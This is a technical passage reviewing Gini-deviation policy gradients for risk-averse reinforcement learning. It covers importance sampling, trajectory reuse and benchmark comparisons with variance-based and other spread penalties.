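For HalfCheetah and Swimmer, Luo and colleagues use PPO to raise the mean return and add the Gini term separately:

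$$\text{PPO gradient}+\frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\min(\rho_i,\zeta)\,\eta_i\,\omega_i .$$

The PPO part uses a separate ratio for each action, while the Gini part uses the ratio of the whole trajectory, capped at $\zeta$. MG keeps all the trajectories and makes five passes over each batch with no stopping rule. Luo and colleagues dropped selection because one PPO update can change the policy a lot, which might leave too few ratios in the range. In the 5 per cent example, only 35 per cent of 500-step trajectories would qualify, and the stopping rule would end the loop.

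The cap limits the influence of any single trajectory. The ratios have no lower limit, but small ratios cause little noise because they only shrink a trajectory's contribution. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the cap introduces bias. Neither of their papers lists the value of $\zeta$ among its settings, so the size of the bias is hard to judge.

The cap also does not limit how far the policy can move. A trajectory whose ratio exceeds $\zeta$ still contributes a gradient in the same direction, with its ratio fixed at $\zeta$, whereas a clipped action in PPO contributes none. The Gini term can therefore keep changing the policy after PPO's own term has stopped doing so.

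### Reweighting both averages

Each trajectory's Gini weight is itself an average over the other trajectories, but the 2023 formula applies the ratio only to the outer average. In 2025, Luo and colleagues pointed out that every expectation needs the ratios. For the average distance between returns, this means replacing $A_i$ with

$$\tilde A_i=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\rho_j\,|R_i-R_j| .$$

Suppose a few updates have made the better runs more likely since the earlier batch, which had returns of 0, 4, 6, 8 and 22.

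| Return | Ratio | $A_i$, old returns | $\tilde A_i$, reweighted | $\rho_iA_i$ | $\rho_i\tilde A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 22 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 24.5 | 21.3 |

A return of 22 is less unusual under the new policy, so its average distance from other returns falls, while the average distance for the return of 0 rises. If MG applies the importance ratios only to the outer average, it still compares the best run with the old policy's returns and so penalises that run too much.

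In the two-path maze, the correct slope of $D$ in $p$ is $11.6-9.76p$, but the 2023 formula gives $11.6-9.76p_{\text{old}}$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability of the short path when the agent collected the batch. This estimate stays fixed until the next batch. If $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, every ratio is still within the selection range, but the estimated slope is 6.72 instead of 8.67, about 23 per cent too low.

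Vijayan and Prashanth had already used the ratio in estimating both the distribution function and its gradient. To estimate the distribution function at $x$, they sum $\rho_i$ over the trajectories with returns up to $x$ and divide by the number of trajectories in the batch. Because the ratios in a batch need not average 1, this estimate can exceed 1, so they cap it at 1. The cap does not help when the ratios average less than 1, because the estimate then never reaches 1. Dividing the ratios by their sum handles both cases, and Luo and colleagues do this when they estimate quantiles for other penalties.

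The 2025 Gini weights, which use the larger of two returns, have another problem when the average ratio isn't 1. If the ratios of the other trajectories average 0.9, each weight gains a term of $-0.1R_i$. This term encourages a high mean return instead of penalising spread. Weights based on distances avoid this error.

Capping the ratios also makes the estimate depend on the constant $b$ again, because $b$ cancels on average only when the ratios are exact. Suppose $p$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 since a large batch was collected. The correct gradient of $D$ with respect to $\theta$ is 1.82. If exact ratios are applied only to the outer average, the estimate averages 2.23, whether it uses average distances or the 2025 weights with $b=26$. If those ratios are capped at $\zeta=2$, the estimate averages 1.41 with average distances and 2.51 with the 2025 weights.

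Reweighting both averages removes one source of bias but adds noise, because it weights each pair of trajectories by the product of two ratios. With ratios between 0.5 and 1.5, that product lies between 0.25 and 2.25, which is manageable. Without a cap, it could be very large for 500-step trajectories.

### More updates from the same trajectories

The later updates are biased even with exact ratios on both averages. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* that importance sampling is unbiased only if the new policy does not depend on the stored trajectories. After the first update, the policy does depend on them, because they were used to compute that update.

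Suppose 25 of 50 runs in the maze take the short path. Their average return is expected to be 12, with a standard error of 2.5, while the long path always returns 10. In about one batch in five, unlucky rewards in the red cell make the short path look worse than the long one. Using such a batch for ten updates repeats the error ten times, and reweighting can't correct it because the batch contains no further information about the red cell.

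Montenegro and colleagues propose combining each new batch with trajectories from earlier ones. To keep the ratios bounded, they replace $\rho$ with

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\nu+\nu\rho},$$

where $\nu$ is between 0 and 1. This never exceeds $1/\nu$. At $\nu=0.2$, a ratio of 1 stays at 1, a ratio of 3 becomes 2.1 and a ratio of 10 becomes 3.6. Unlike selection, the formula discards nothing, and unlike a hard cap, it still gives larger ratios more weight.

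They prove that reusing all past trajectories brings the squared length of the gradient below $\epsilon$ with a number of trajectories proportional to $1/\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. An ordinary policy gradient needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many trajectories without reuse and roughly twice as many with it. The theorem covers only the mean return and assumes that the variance of the ratio between any two policies stays below a fixed limit. For long trajectories that limit may have to be enormous. With 500 steps, single-step differences of 5 per cent give a variance of 2.5, but differences of 20 per cent give more than 300 million.

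Neither paper by Luo and colleagues compares MG with and without reuse, so there is little direct evidence of how much it helps. The 2025 study used no importance sampling in the maze, lunar landing or the inverted pendulum, and made one update per batch. Only HalfCheetah, with 12 trajectories per batch, used the PPO version with capped ratios. MG still learned to avoid risk in the other three tasks, so reuse is not essential. In the maze, a larger step size may have compensated for the lack of reuse. The 2025 study used 0.001 for three of its four kinds of noise, against 0.0001 in 2023, so one step moved the policy about as far as ten of the earlier ones.

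### Evidence from PPO

The best recent evidence on when reuse helps comes from risk-neutral learning. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to get more updates from PPO's data. One makes more passes over the newest batch, while the other keeps the last few batches and draws each update's data equally from all of them. The table shows the average final return over ten runs. Within each pair of columns, both methods make the same number of updates.

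| Task | PPO | 4 times the passes | Last 4 batches | 8 times the passes | Last 8 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.35 | −6.76 | −4.25 | −7.97 | −4.15 |
| Walker2d | 2,430 | 682 | 3,740 | 392 | 3,650 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 1,190 | 3,220 | 415 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,330 | 4,840 | 5,960 | 3,940 | 5,870 |

Making four times as many passes over the same batch worsened performance in three of the four tasks, severely in Walker2d and Hopper. Using the last four batches improved average performance in all four tasks, though only slightly in Reacher. The benefit therefore came from the additional data, not just the additional updates.

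Using eight batches was usually no better than using four, and in Hopper it was worse than no reuse. Montenegro and colleagues suspect several causes. With eight batches, PPO made 2,560 updates per batch instead of 320, only 8 of the 64 samples in each update were new, and the older samples had outdated advantage estimates. When they kept the number of updates fixed and gave each update more data, eight batches beat ordinary PPO in Hopper, by 2,750 to 2,530.

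MG's inner loop is more like making extra passes over one batch than using several batches, because it reuses the same trajectories for each update. It is much milder, with at most ten updates per batch, and the REINFORCE version stops when the ratios spread too far, so PPO's collapse does not imply that MG's loop is harmful. But the results suggest that MG would gain more from keeping earlier batches than from updating more often on the newest one. This could matter most in HalfCheetah, where a batch of 10 trajectories contains only 45 pairs of returns, while four batches would contain 780.

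The number of batches that worked for PPO is unlikely to carry over to whole-trajectory ratios. PPO's ratios cover one action at a time, so they don't multiply over hundreds of steps, but PPO does not correct for changes in how often the policy visits each state and relies on the policies staying close together. Whole-trajectory ratios do correct for these changes, but after 500 steps they may be too noisy to use even within one batch.

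One technique from the study, the balance heuristic, does suit whole trajectories. It divides a trajectory's probability under the current policy by its average probability under all the policies that supplied the data. If the current policy is one of $k$ such policies, with equal batches, this ratio cannot exceed $k$, however long the trajectory is. The limit holds exactly only until the next update. The method also requires storing the old policies, and it introduces its own bias because later policies depend on earlier trajectories. In the PPO experiments, it was not consistently better than ordinary ratios.

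MG could avoid whole-trajectory ratios, though this is untested. The Gini weight is the same for every action in a trajectory, so MG could subtract $\lambda$ times that weight from each action's advantage and use the result in PPO's clipped objective. The first update on each batch would have the same gradient as before. Later updates would ignore changes in the states visited, as PPO already does for the mean return. But the penalty would no longer depend on a product of 500 ratios, and clipping would limit how far it could change the policy.

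## Results against risk-neutral and variance-based methods

In 2023, Luo and colleagues compared MG with four variance-based methods: MVO, Tamar's method, MVP and MVPI. In every task except the maze, they also trained risk-neutral agents with REINFORCE, PPO or TD3 to show how an agent behaves without a risk penalty. They tested whether MG learns a risk-averse policy where the variance-based methods fail to, and whether it also works in larger tasks with discrete or continuous actions.

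Each modified environment has a noisy option and a less noisy one, so that where the agent goes shows whether it is risk-averse.

| Task | Noisy option | Standard deviation of the noise | Quiet option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering the red cell | 12.5 | The long path |
| LunarLander | Landing on the right | 90, once | Landing on the left |
| InvertedPendulum | Cart to the right of 0.01 | 10 at each step | Staying to the left |
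| HalfCheetah | Robot to the left of −3 | 10 at each step | Running to the right |
| Swimmer | Robot to the right of 0.5 | 10 at each step | Swimming to the left |

Luo and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds and used the same network architecture within each task. They present the results almost entirely as learning curves and state few final numbers.

### The maze

The maze policy has 144 parameters, one for each combination of cell and move. Luo and colleagues measured the risk-averse rate as the share of training episodes so far in which the agent took the best path round the red cell.

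| Method | Goal pays 20 | Goal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| MG | Learns the long path | Learns the long path |
| MVO | Performs well | Fails to reach the goal |
| MVP | Takes the long path much less often than MG | Does worse than at 20 |
| Tamar's method | Fails to reach the goal | Fails to reach the goal |
| MVPI | Finds the long path | Fails |

Luo and colleagues write that the larger goal reward hurt MVO, MVP and Tamar's method. But they add in the appendix that Tamar's method could not reach the goal at either reward, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of the increase. Their account of MVPI is inconsistent. When discussing a goal reward of 20, they say that MVPI's modified reward kept the agent from the goal, but in the results section they report this failure only at 40. The results section is probably right, because at 20 the long path to the goal has the highest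 return under the modified reward.

The risk-averse rate reflects both caution and speed of learning. An agent that discovers the long path a third of the way through training and never leaves it ends with a rate of 67 per cent. Occasional wrong moves also lower the rate, since a policy that picks the right move 98 per cent of the time completes all 11 moves correctly in only 80 per cent of runs. MVP's low rate could therefore partly reflect slow learning.

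MVO's failure at 40 is the most informative result because MVO failed to find a policy that its own objective rates far higher, so the failure cannot come from variance ranking the policies wrongly. With $\lambda=1$, the long path scores 30 on that objective, while an agent that never reaches the goal scores about −100.

One possible explanation is the trap described earlier, in which a variance penalty discourages a half-trained agent from reaching the goal. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 barely changes the range of success rates over which this happens, but it makes the push away from the goal up to 40 per cent stronger.

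The other explanation is noise in the gradient estimate. For an agent that reaches the goal and tries both paths equally often, the noise rises twelvefold between the two rewards. This makes noise the more likely cause, but the evidence isn't conclusive. An agent that still fails in nearly every run has an average return near −100 at both rewards, so its gradient estimates are about equally noisy. If MVO went wrong that early, the twelvefold increase would not explain its failure.

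Luo and colleagues list one set of training settings for both goal rewards in the maze, 20 and 40, and they compared different values of $\lambda$ only at 20. MG therefore tolerated the change to 40 without new tuning, but the experiment doesn't show how well the other methods would have done if they had been tuned for 40.

### LunarLander

In LunarLander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. Coming to rest earns 100 points, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. Luo and colleagues divided the ground at the middle of the pad and gave landings on the right an additional reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 90.

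MG earned about the same return as REINFORCE and landed more often on the left. Its returns had lower variance and Gini deviation. None of the four variance methods learned a reasonable policy. Partway through training, MVP learned to land but soon lost the ability.

Luo and colleagues blame MVP's collapse on the squared return, which becomes large once the agent lands successfully. The size of MVP's weights supports this. Suppose the average return has reached 200. At the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.2, MVP's target is 202.5, and a run that returns exactly 200 has a weight of

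$$2\times202.5\times200-200^2=41{,}000 .$$

The weight would be about −6 without the constant $y^2$, which has no effect on average. This useless part of the update grows with the square of the return as the agent gets better at landing.

MVPI failed for a different reason. At $\lambda=0.2$, it changes the reward for landing to roughly $100-0.2\times100^2=-1{,}900$, so the agent learns not to land.

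In a later experiment, Luo replaced the variance with the standard deviation, which scales with the rewards in the same way as Gini deviation. The agent earned a much better return than MVO's but still did not learn to favour the left. The improvement suggests that scale was a large part of MVO's problem. The remaining failure is harder to interpret because the method still used squared returns without subtracting the mean. If returns average 200 with a standard deviation of 50, the useful part of a run's weight is typically about 25, while the part that only adds noise is 400. This noise, rather than a weakness of standard deviation as a penalty, may be why the agent did not favour the left.

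### Noisy regions for three robots

The next three tasks use the MuJoCo simulator. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole and earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot, and Swimmer is a chain of three segments that moves through a fluid. Both earn points for speed and lose points for large control inputs.

Luo and colleagues modified the tasks so that agents could act cautiously and their caution could be observed. They added the robot's horizontal position to the observations in HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The original reward in both tasks favours movement to the right, so they rewarded speed in either direction. In InvertedPendulum, they cut the range of random starting speeds to a twentieth of its usual size, because a higher speed could carry the cart into the noisy region before the agent could avoid it.

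The experiments compared the methods by their return and by the share of time steps spent in the noisy region. Both measures are needed because an agent can avoid the noise by failing at the task. A HalfCheetah robot that stands still never reaches the noisy region, and a pendulum agent that drops the pole at once spends little time there. MG did better on both measures than the other methods that penalise the spread of the whole return. When those methods learned to avoid risk, MG's returns were usually no more variable than theirs, whether measured by variance or by Gini deviation.

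If the reward for speed is the same in both directions, a risk-neutral robot may pick a direction early by chance and keep it. When half of the ten seeds go each way, the standard error of the average visiting rate is about 16 percentage points, so a modest gap between two methods could be due to chance, although a large one is meaningful.

MVPI also learned to avoid the noisy region in all three tasks. Its modified reward suits these tasks well, since at $\lambda=0.2$ an ordinary pendulum step is still worth about 0.8 points, while a noisy one is worth about −19 on average. The contrast with LunarLander comes from the size of the ordinary rewards, because squaring a reward of 1 does not make it larger.

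Luo and colleagues plotted MVPI and TD3 separately from the other methods because these two algorithms update their networks at every step, which makes a comparison by episode difficult. The researchers trained both for a million steps, which equals 2,000 full episodes, or 200 of MG's batches in HalfCheetah. MG would make at most 1,000 updates from those batches. The separate plots are reasonable, but they don't show whether MG or MVPI is the better choice for these tasks.

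### Noise that fades with distance

In two further versions of HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the noise starts just to the right of the starting position and fades as the robot moves on. Its standard deviation at position $x>0$ is $10(1-x/20)$, which reaches zero at $x=20$. The agent earns points only for forward speed. Luo and colleagues argue that it must go as far forward as possible to combine a high return with low risk. Only MG clearly tended to do this.

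Moving far forward is less risky than lingering near the start, but it is not the least risky option. A robot that never sets off meets no noise at all. Whether it should set off depends on how the penalty adds up along the way. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each of $k$ steps gives

$$V=100\,k,\qquad D=\frac{10\sqrt k}{\sqrt\pi}\approx5.64\sqrt k .$$

Each noisy step adds the same amount to a variance penalty, whereas the Gini deviation penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) grows by 5.6 on the first noisy step and by about 0.3 on the hundredth. If the robot takes 100 steps to cover the 20 units at a steady pace, the fading noise has a total variance of about 3,300 and a Gini deviation of about 33. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value Luo and colleagues used for MVP and MVPI, the variance penalty for the crossing is roughly 670 points. MG would subtract only about 33 points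 even at $\lambda=1$.

A robot trained with a variance penalty may therefore have stayed back because that was the best policy at the chosen weight. Luo and colleagues attribute MVPI's failure to its use of per-step variance. But when the noise is independent across steps, the per-step variances add up to the variance of the return, so a penalty on the return's variance with the same $\lambda$ would also have discouraged the crossing.

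The slower growth of Gini deviation is a disadvantage in the position-based tasks. An agent that already spends 400 steps in the noisy region gains only 0.14 by removing one of them, so it has little incentive to leave gradually, even though it would gain 113 by leaving altogether.

### How heavily each method penalised the noise

The same value of $\lambda$ has a very different effect under variance than under Gini deviation. Luo and colleagues nevertheless searched similar ranges for both, and in LunarLander they tried the same three values (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) for MVO and MG. They used as a reference the range from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, whose main method penalises single rewards.

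The table shows how many points the chosen weights subtract for the noisy option, assuming no discounting and no variation other than the added noise.

| Noisy behaviour | MG | MVP | MVO | Reward for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the red cell | 8 | 16 | 157 | 20 for the goal |
| Landing on the right | 30 | 1,620 | 3,240 | 100 for landing |
| 50 noisy steps with the pendulum | 40 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 for a full episode |

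In LunarLander, MVO's penalty for landing on the right is about a hundred times MG's. Even an agent that always lands on the left would lose 160 points under MVO, more than the reward for landing, if its returns had a standard deviation of only 20. Tamar's method squares the amount by which the variance exceeds a limit, which Luo and colleagues set at 50. With their coefficient of 0.2, the penalty for always landing on the right is 13 million points.

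A much smaller weight could have worked in this task. The added noise has mean zero, so if the two sides are otherwise alike, any positive $\lambda$ favours landing on the left. If a safe landing returns 200 points more than a crash, a variance penalty discourages an agent that seldom lands safely from doing so more often only when $\lambda$ exceeds $1/200=0.005$. At $\lambda=0.004$, the penalty for landing on the right would be 32 points, close to MG's penalty. The smallest weight that Luo and colleagues tried for any variance method in LunarLander was 0.2, or 50 times that value.

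In the maze, any weight on variance that favours the long path also discourages an agent from reaching the goal when it rarely succeeds, so a smaller weight would not be enough. Gini deviation avoids this conflict for weights between 0.298 and 1, which gives it an advantage there as an objective. Better tuning of MVO would reduce the gap without removing it.

Heavy weights cannot explain every failure. In the position-based tasks, MVPI at $\lambda=0.2$ subtracts 20 points for each noisy step, as MVP does, and it still learned. But MVPI does not penalise differences between good and bad runs. A pendulum agent that sometimes balances for 50 steps and sometimes for 450 has highly variable returns even if it never enters the noisy region. A penalty on return variance then creates an incentive to fail consistently, whereas every quiet step still earns points under MVPI's modified reward.

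### Estimators, baselines and step sizes

The variance methods (MVO, MVP and Tamar's method) also had weaker gradient estimates than MG because they used squared returns without centring them. The pairwise estimator would have fixed this, but Luo and colleagues did not test it.

MVO also split each batch to obtain an unbiased product of expectations. In LunarLander this leaves 15 runs for estimating the mean return $J$. If half of the runs land on the right, the standard error of that estimate is at least 16. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the mean changes MVO's gradient by

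$$2\lambda\varepsilon\,\nabla J .$$

At $\lambda=0.4$, an error of $\varepsilon=16$ changes the gradient by about 13 times $\nabla J$, the gradient of the mean return, and the sign of the change is random. A typical batch could therefore push the agent strongly towards or away from better landings, depending only on the luck of its 15 runs. At $\lambda=0.004$, the same error would change the gradient by 13 per cent of $\nabla J$.

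MG and MVO used a value baseline in the maze, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum, but MVP and Tamar's method did not, because Luo and colleagues followed the original algorithms strictly. This is a fair test of the algorithms as published, but MG's lead over these two methods reflects both a different penalty and a better estimator for the mean. For HalfCheetah and Swimmer, Luo and colleagues gave all the policy-gradient methods a PPO term with a value function. Tamar's method and MVP still updated after every episode, so their PPO term learned from one episode at a time, while MG's used ten.

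Learning rates also differed between methods. In LunarLander, Luo and colleagues tried 0.0007, 0.0003 and 0.00007 for each method, and chose the largest for REINFORCE and MG and the smallest for MVO, MVP and Tamar's method. These choices are at the edges of the range tested, so better values may lie outside it. The networks used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a learning rate ten times smaller means much smaller steps.

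The maze used ordinary gradient steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for MVO and 0.0001 for MG. For an agent that tries both paths equally often, the penalty's average push is about 0.0004 per update for MVO and 0.0002 for MG, so MVO was no slower to become cautious. But its push towards a higher mean return was ten times weaker, and it had to learn to reach the goal while the stronger penalty pulled it away.

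These differences help explain why MG's agents often had lower variance, as well as higher returns, than agents trained specifically to reduce variance. A policy with both a higher mean and a lower variance than another scores higher on every mean-variance objective, whatever $\lambda$ is. In these cases, the variance methods had failed to optimise their own objective. The experiments are good evidence that MG is easier to train than these particular algorithms, but weaker evidence that Gini deviation is better to minimise than variance.

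### What caution costs in these tasks

In most of the tasks, choosing the low-variance option lowers the average return little or not at all. The noise for landing on the right and the noise in the robot tasks have mean zero, and a pendulum balances equally well on either side of the line. HalfCheetah may move more easily in one direction than the other, but the added noise does not change the average reward for either. Only the maze is designed so that the low-variance route has a lower average return, by 2 points out of 12 when the goal reward is 20.

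These tasks therefore test whether a method can detect and avoid noise while still learning the main skill. They are a weaker test of the trade-off that $\lambda$ is meant to control. An investor or a traffic planner usually has to give up some average return for a more predictable one. MG and REINFORCE earn similar returns in LunarLander, but this does not mean that an investor or planner could reduce risk with as little loss of average return.

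The choice of tasks also limits the range of noise tested. Luo and colleagues left out other MuJoCo tasks because risk-neutral learning failed when they added similar noise. They reasoned that if the risk-neutral agent fails, nobody can tell why a risk-averse one does. This makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but it excludes settings where noise makes learning itself difficult. A risk-averse method might be especially useful in those settings if avoiding the noise also gave it cleaner data, or it might fail too.

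### Later tests by other researchers

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, used MG as a baseline for a method of their own, rsEAC. Their method maximises the entropic risk measure,

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx J+\frac\beta2V ,$$

where a negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. The approximation holds for small $\beta$ and is exact when returns follow a normal distribution.

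Granados and Pacheco used the same noisy regions and noise as Luo and colleagues for HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They added Ant, a four-legged robot, with slightly smaller noise (standard deviation 7) to the right of 0.5. For MG and MVPI, they used the code and settings that Luo and colleagues published. They trained every method for a million steps with ten seeds and tested the agents on 20 episodes every 10,000 steps.

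They report that rsEAC avoided the noisy regions and earned average returns comparable to those of the baselines. It matched MVPI overall and beat it in Ant. It also beat R-AC, an earlier method for the same risk measure, in every task. They show MG's results only as curves, without separate numbers. They did not run MVO, MVP or Tamar's method, and they rely on the 2023 paper when they describe MG as better than other return-variance methods. Their study therefore uses MG independently but does not replicate its main comparison.

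The equal budget makes their test harder for MG than the original one. MG gets only about 200 batches from a million steps, while methods based on TD3 can learn from stored experience after almost every step. The comparison is fair for someone who needs to limit the number of steps, and it shows how much experience MG uses for each batch.

An agent can learn to avoid the same noisy regions with what is close to a variance penalty, if the weight is small and the learner is stable. Granados and Pacheco chose $\beta$ for rsEAC from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025, which by the approximation above correspond to weights on return variance of 0.025, 0.005 and 0.00125. Luo and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 for MVP in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which is 8 to 160 times as large. The learner matters too, because R-AC has the same objective and did worse, even though the values Granados and Pacheco tried for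 it included −0.01 and −0.05.

Luo and Delage used similar versions of the maze, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum tasks to compare CVaR methods with one another and with REINFORCE. The closest study to a repeat of the comparison between variance and Gini deviation is the 2025 one by Luo and colleagues, which tests both penalties in the same REINFORCE and PPO frameworks. It is not independent, since three of its four authors also wrote the 2023 paper.

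## Gini deviation beside other penalties

In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested variance, Gini deviation and seven other measures of spread as penalties in the same two algorithms, with REINFORCE for the maze, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum, and PPO for HalfCheetah. Every penalty was therefore combined with the same mean term, unlike in the 2023 comparison. The step sizes and the quality of the gradient estimates still differed.

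The table defines the nine measures and gives their values for the short path through the maze. Here $m$ is the median return, and $(J-G)_+$ is the shortfall below the mean, or zero if there is none.

| Measure | Definition | Short path | Gradient estimate, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}[(G-J)^2]$ | 156.8 | Unbiased, two sample sets |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | 12.5 | Unbiased, two sample sets |
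| Semi-variance | $\mathbb{E}[(J-G)_+^2]$ | 78.4 | Unbiased, two sample sets |
| Semi-standard deviation | Square root of the semi-variance | 8.9 | Unbiased, two sample sets |
| Mean deviation | $\mathbb{E}\lvert G-J\rvert$ | 11.2 | Unbiased, two sample sets |
| Mean-median deviation | $\mathbb{E}\lvert G-m\rvert$ | 11.2 | Biased, one set |
| Inter-quantile range | $q_{0.9}-q_{0.1}$ | 28 | Biased, one set |
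| CVaR deviation | $J-\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ | 14 | Biased, one set |
| Gini deviation | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lvert R_1-R_2\rvert$ | 6.72 | Unbiased, one set |

The estimates in four rows are biased, although the table lists them as unbiased. For mean deviation, semi-variance and semi-standard deviation, the estimates replace $J$ with the average of the other returns, inside an absolute value or a square. A run whose return equals the true mean should have a weight of zero, but its estimated weight is never negative and often positive, so the error does not average out. The estimates for standard deviation and semi-standard deviation also divide by an estimated quantity, which adds bias. These errors shrink as the batch grows and probably matter little with 50 trajectories. Only variance and Gini deviation have unbiased estimates, and the one for Gini deviation needs a fixed bound $b$.

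For mean-median deviation and CVaR deviation, the bias comes from using a sample quantile in place of the true one, and it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The gradient of the inter-quantile range is harder to estimate because its formula divides by the density of returns at both quantiles. The method therefore has to fit a smooth density curve to a few dozen returns, and Luo and colleagues give no bound on the resulting error.

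The study also contains two errors about coherence. Its summary table lists mean-median deviation as incoherent, while its appendix proves the opposite. The appendix is right because the median minimises the average absolute distance. Measuring a sum of two variables from the sum of their medians, instead of from its own median, therefore cannot decrease the average distance, and by the triangle inequality the result is at most the sum of the two deviations. The second error is the appendix's claim that CVaR deviation is incoherent when it uses the lower tail, as in the experiments. The lower-tail deviation of $G$ is the upper-tail deviation of $-G$, which the same appendix proves coherent.

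CVaR deviation and Gini deviation are close relatives. With CVaR deviation, the objective is a mixture of the mean and CVaR:

$$J-\lambda\,(J-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)=(1-\lambda)\,J+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

Rearranging Ogryczak's formula for $J-D$ gives

$$D=2\int_0^1 p\,\big(J-\mathrm{CVaR}_p\big)\,dp ,$$

so Gini deviation is a weighted average of the CVaR deviations at every level. Luo and colleagues present the similar performance of the two as a finding that nobody could have been sure of beforehand. This identity makes it much less surprising.

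### The maze under four kinds of noise

The red cell's reward again averages −1, but the study gives it four kinds of noise. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 20. Uniform noise puts the reward anywhere between −25 and 23. Pareto noise caps the reward at 9 but allows rare, very large losses. A handcrafted mixture usually pays between −2 and 0, with a 5 per cent chance of about −56 and another 5 per cent chance of about 55. (The printed probabilities add up to 1.05. Changing the first from 0.95 to 0.9 fixes the total and gives the right mean.)

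All the measures except variance and semi-variance led the agent to the long path. CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation and semi-standard deviation did so fairly steadily under all four kinds of noise, with CVaR deviation slightly faster than the other three.

The chosen weights help explain why different formulas gave similar results. For Gaussian noise, the seven successful measures are fixed multiples of the standard deviation, so switching between them only rescales $\lambda$. The next table shows how many points each penalty subtracts for the noise alone, at the $\lambda$ that Luo and colleagues chose. The second column is for LunarLander, where landing on the right adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100.

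| Penalty | Red cell, Gaussian noise | Landing on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Gini deviation | 11 | 34 |
| Mean-median deviation | 11 | 48 |
| Mean deviation | 13 | 48 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 40 |
| Inter-quantile range | 15 | 103 |
| CVaR deviation | 17 | 56 |
| Semi-standard deviation | 17 | 42 |
| Semi-variance | 20 | 2,000 |
| Variance | 40 | 4,000 |

In the maze, variance and semi-variance used $\lambda=0.1$, the smallest value searched. This weight is still large enough to discourage the half-trained agent, whose return is either 10 or −100, from reaching the goal. Until the success rate reaches about 45 per cent, raising it increases the variance penalty more than it increases the mean return. The same happens with semi-variance between success rates of 5 and 62 per cent. Like the 2023 study, the 2025 study therefore does not show how well variance would perform with a suitable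 weight.

The noise that a high average return adds to the usual variance formula cannot explain the failure of semi-variance, because the semi-variance estimate measures each return from the mean. The weight and the squaring remain possible causes.

Luo and colleagues attribute the noise in variance gradients to squaring, and they measured the noise in each penalty's gradient during training with Gaussian rewards. Variance and semi-variance had by far the noisiest gradients. The inter-quantile range and standard deviation were fairly noisy at first, while mean deviation and semi-standard deviation had little noise throughout. But this comparison uses absolute noise, and a gradient in squared points is larger to begin with. If every reward were ten times as large, the variance of the gradient estimate would rise 10,000-fold for the variance penalty and 100-fold for Gini deviation, but neither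 estimate would be noisier relative to its own gradient.

Some of the seven successful measures did worse under particular kinds of noise. The inter-quantile range did poorly with the handcrafted mixture because the rare extremes lie outside the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Luo and colleagues say that this slows learning, but it also makes the objective higher for the short path at the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.3. The inter-quantile range of the short path's returns under this noise is only about 1.8 points, although their standard deviation is nearly 18. The penalty is therefore about half a point, less than the 2 points lost by taking the detour.

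The density estimate may explain why the agent still learned the long path. The smoothing method sets its width from the standard deviation of the returns, which extreme returns inflate. With 50 runs along the short path, the method would underestimate the density at both quantiles by a factor of about ten, making the penalty's gradient about ten times too strong.

Mean-median deviation had trouble with the handcrafted and uniform noise. Its gradient formula has separate cases for returns below and above the median, and Luo and colleagues explain that a run exactly at the median falls into both, with contributions that cancel. In their final formula the two contributions have the same sign, so they would double instead. Neither error needs to arise. Both cases of the formula reduce to the weight

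$$\lvert R_i-m\rvert+(m-b),$$

and the second part is the same for every trajectory, so it can go. A run at the median then has a weight of zero, and counting it twice does no harm.

Standard deviation did worse with Pareto and uniform noise. Luo and colleagues suggest that it needs noise close to Gaussian, and they count the handcrafted mixture as close. That is hard to accept, because the mixture has 90 per cent of its mass in a band 2 points wide and the rest more than 50 points away. Lower learning rates may be a simpler partial explanation. Standard deviation used a rate of 0.0007 with Pareto and uniform noise and 0.001 in the other two cases. The inter-quantile range also had lower rates under the two kinds of noise where it did poorly. Luo and colleagues lowered a rate only when the common one was too large for a method, so instability may have been the original problem, but smaller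 steps also make a learning curve rise more slowly.

With Gaussian noise, they varied the learning rate and $\lambda$ one at a time. Most measures worked over similar ranges of learning rates, though the range was somewhat wider for CVaR deviation, mean deviation and semi-standard deviation. CVaR deviation and semi-standard deviation also worked over the widest range of $\lambda$, followed by Gini deviation. The inter-quantile range was extremely sensitive to $\lambda$, possibly because it changes in jumps. For the half-trained agent, it is zero when the success rate is below 10 per cent and 110 points when the rate is between 10 and 90 per cent.

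### Landing, balancing and running

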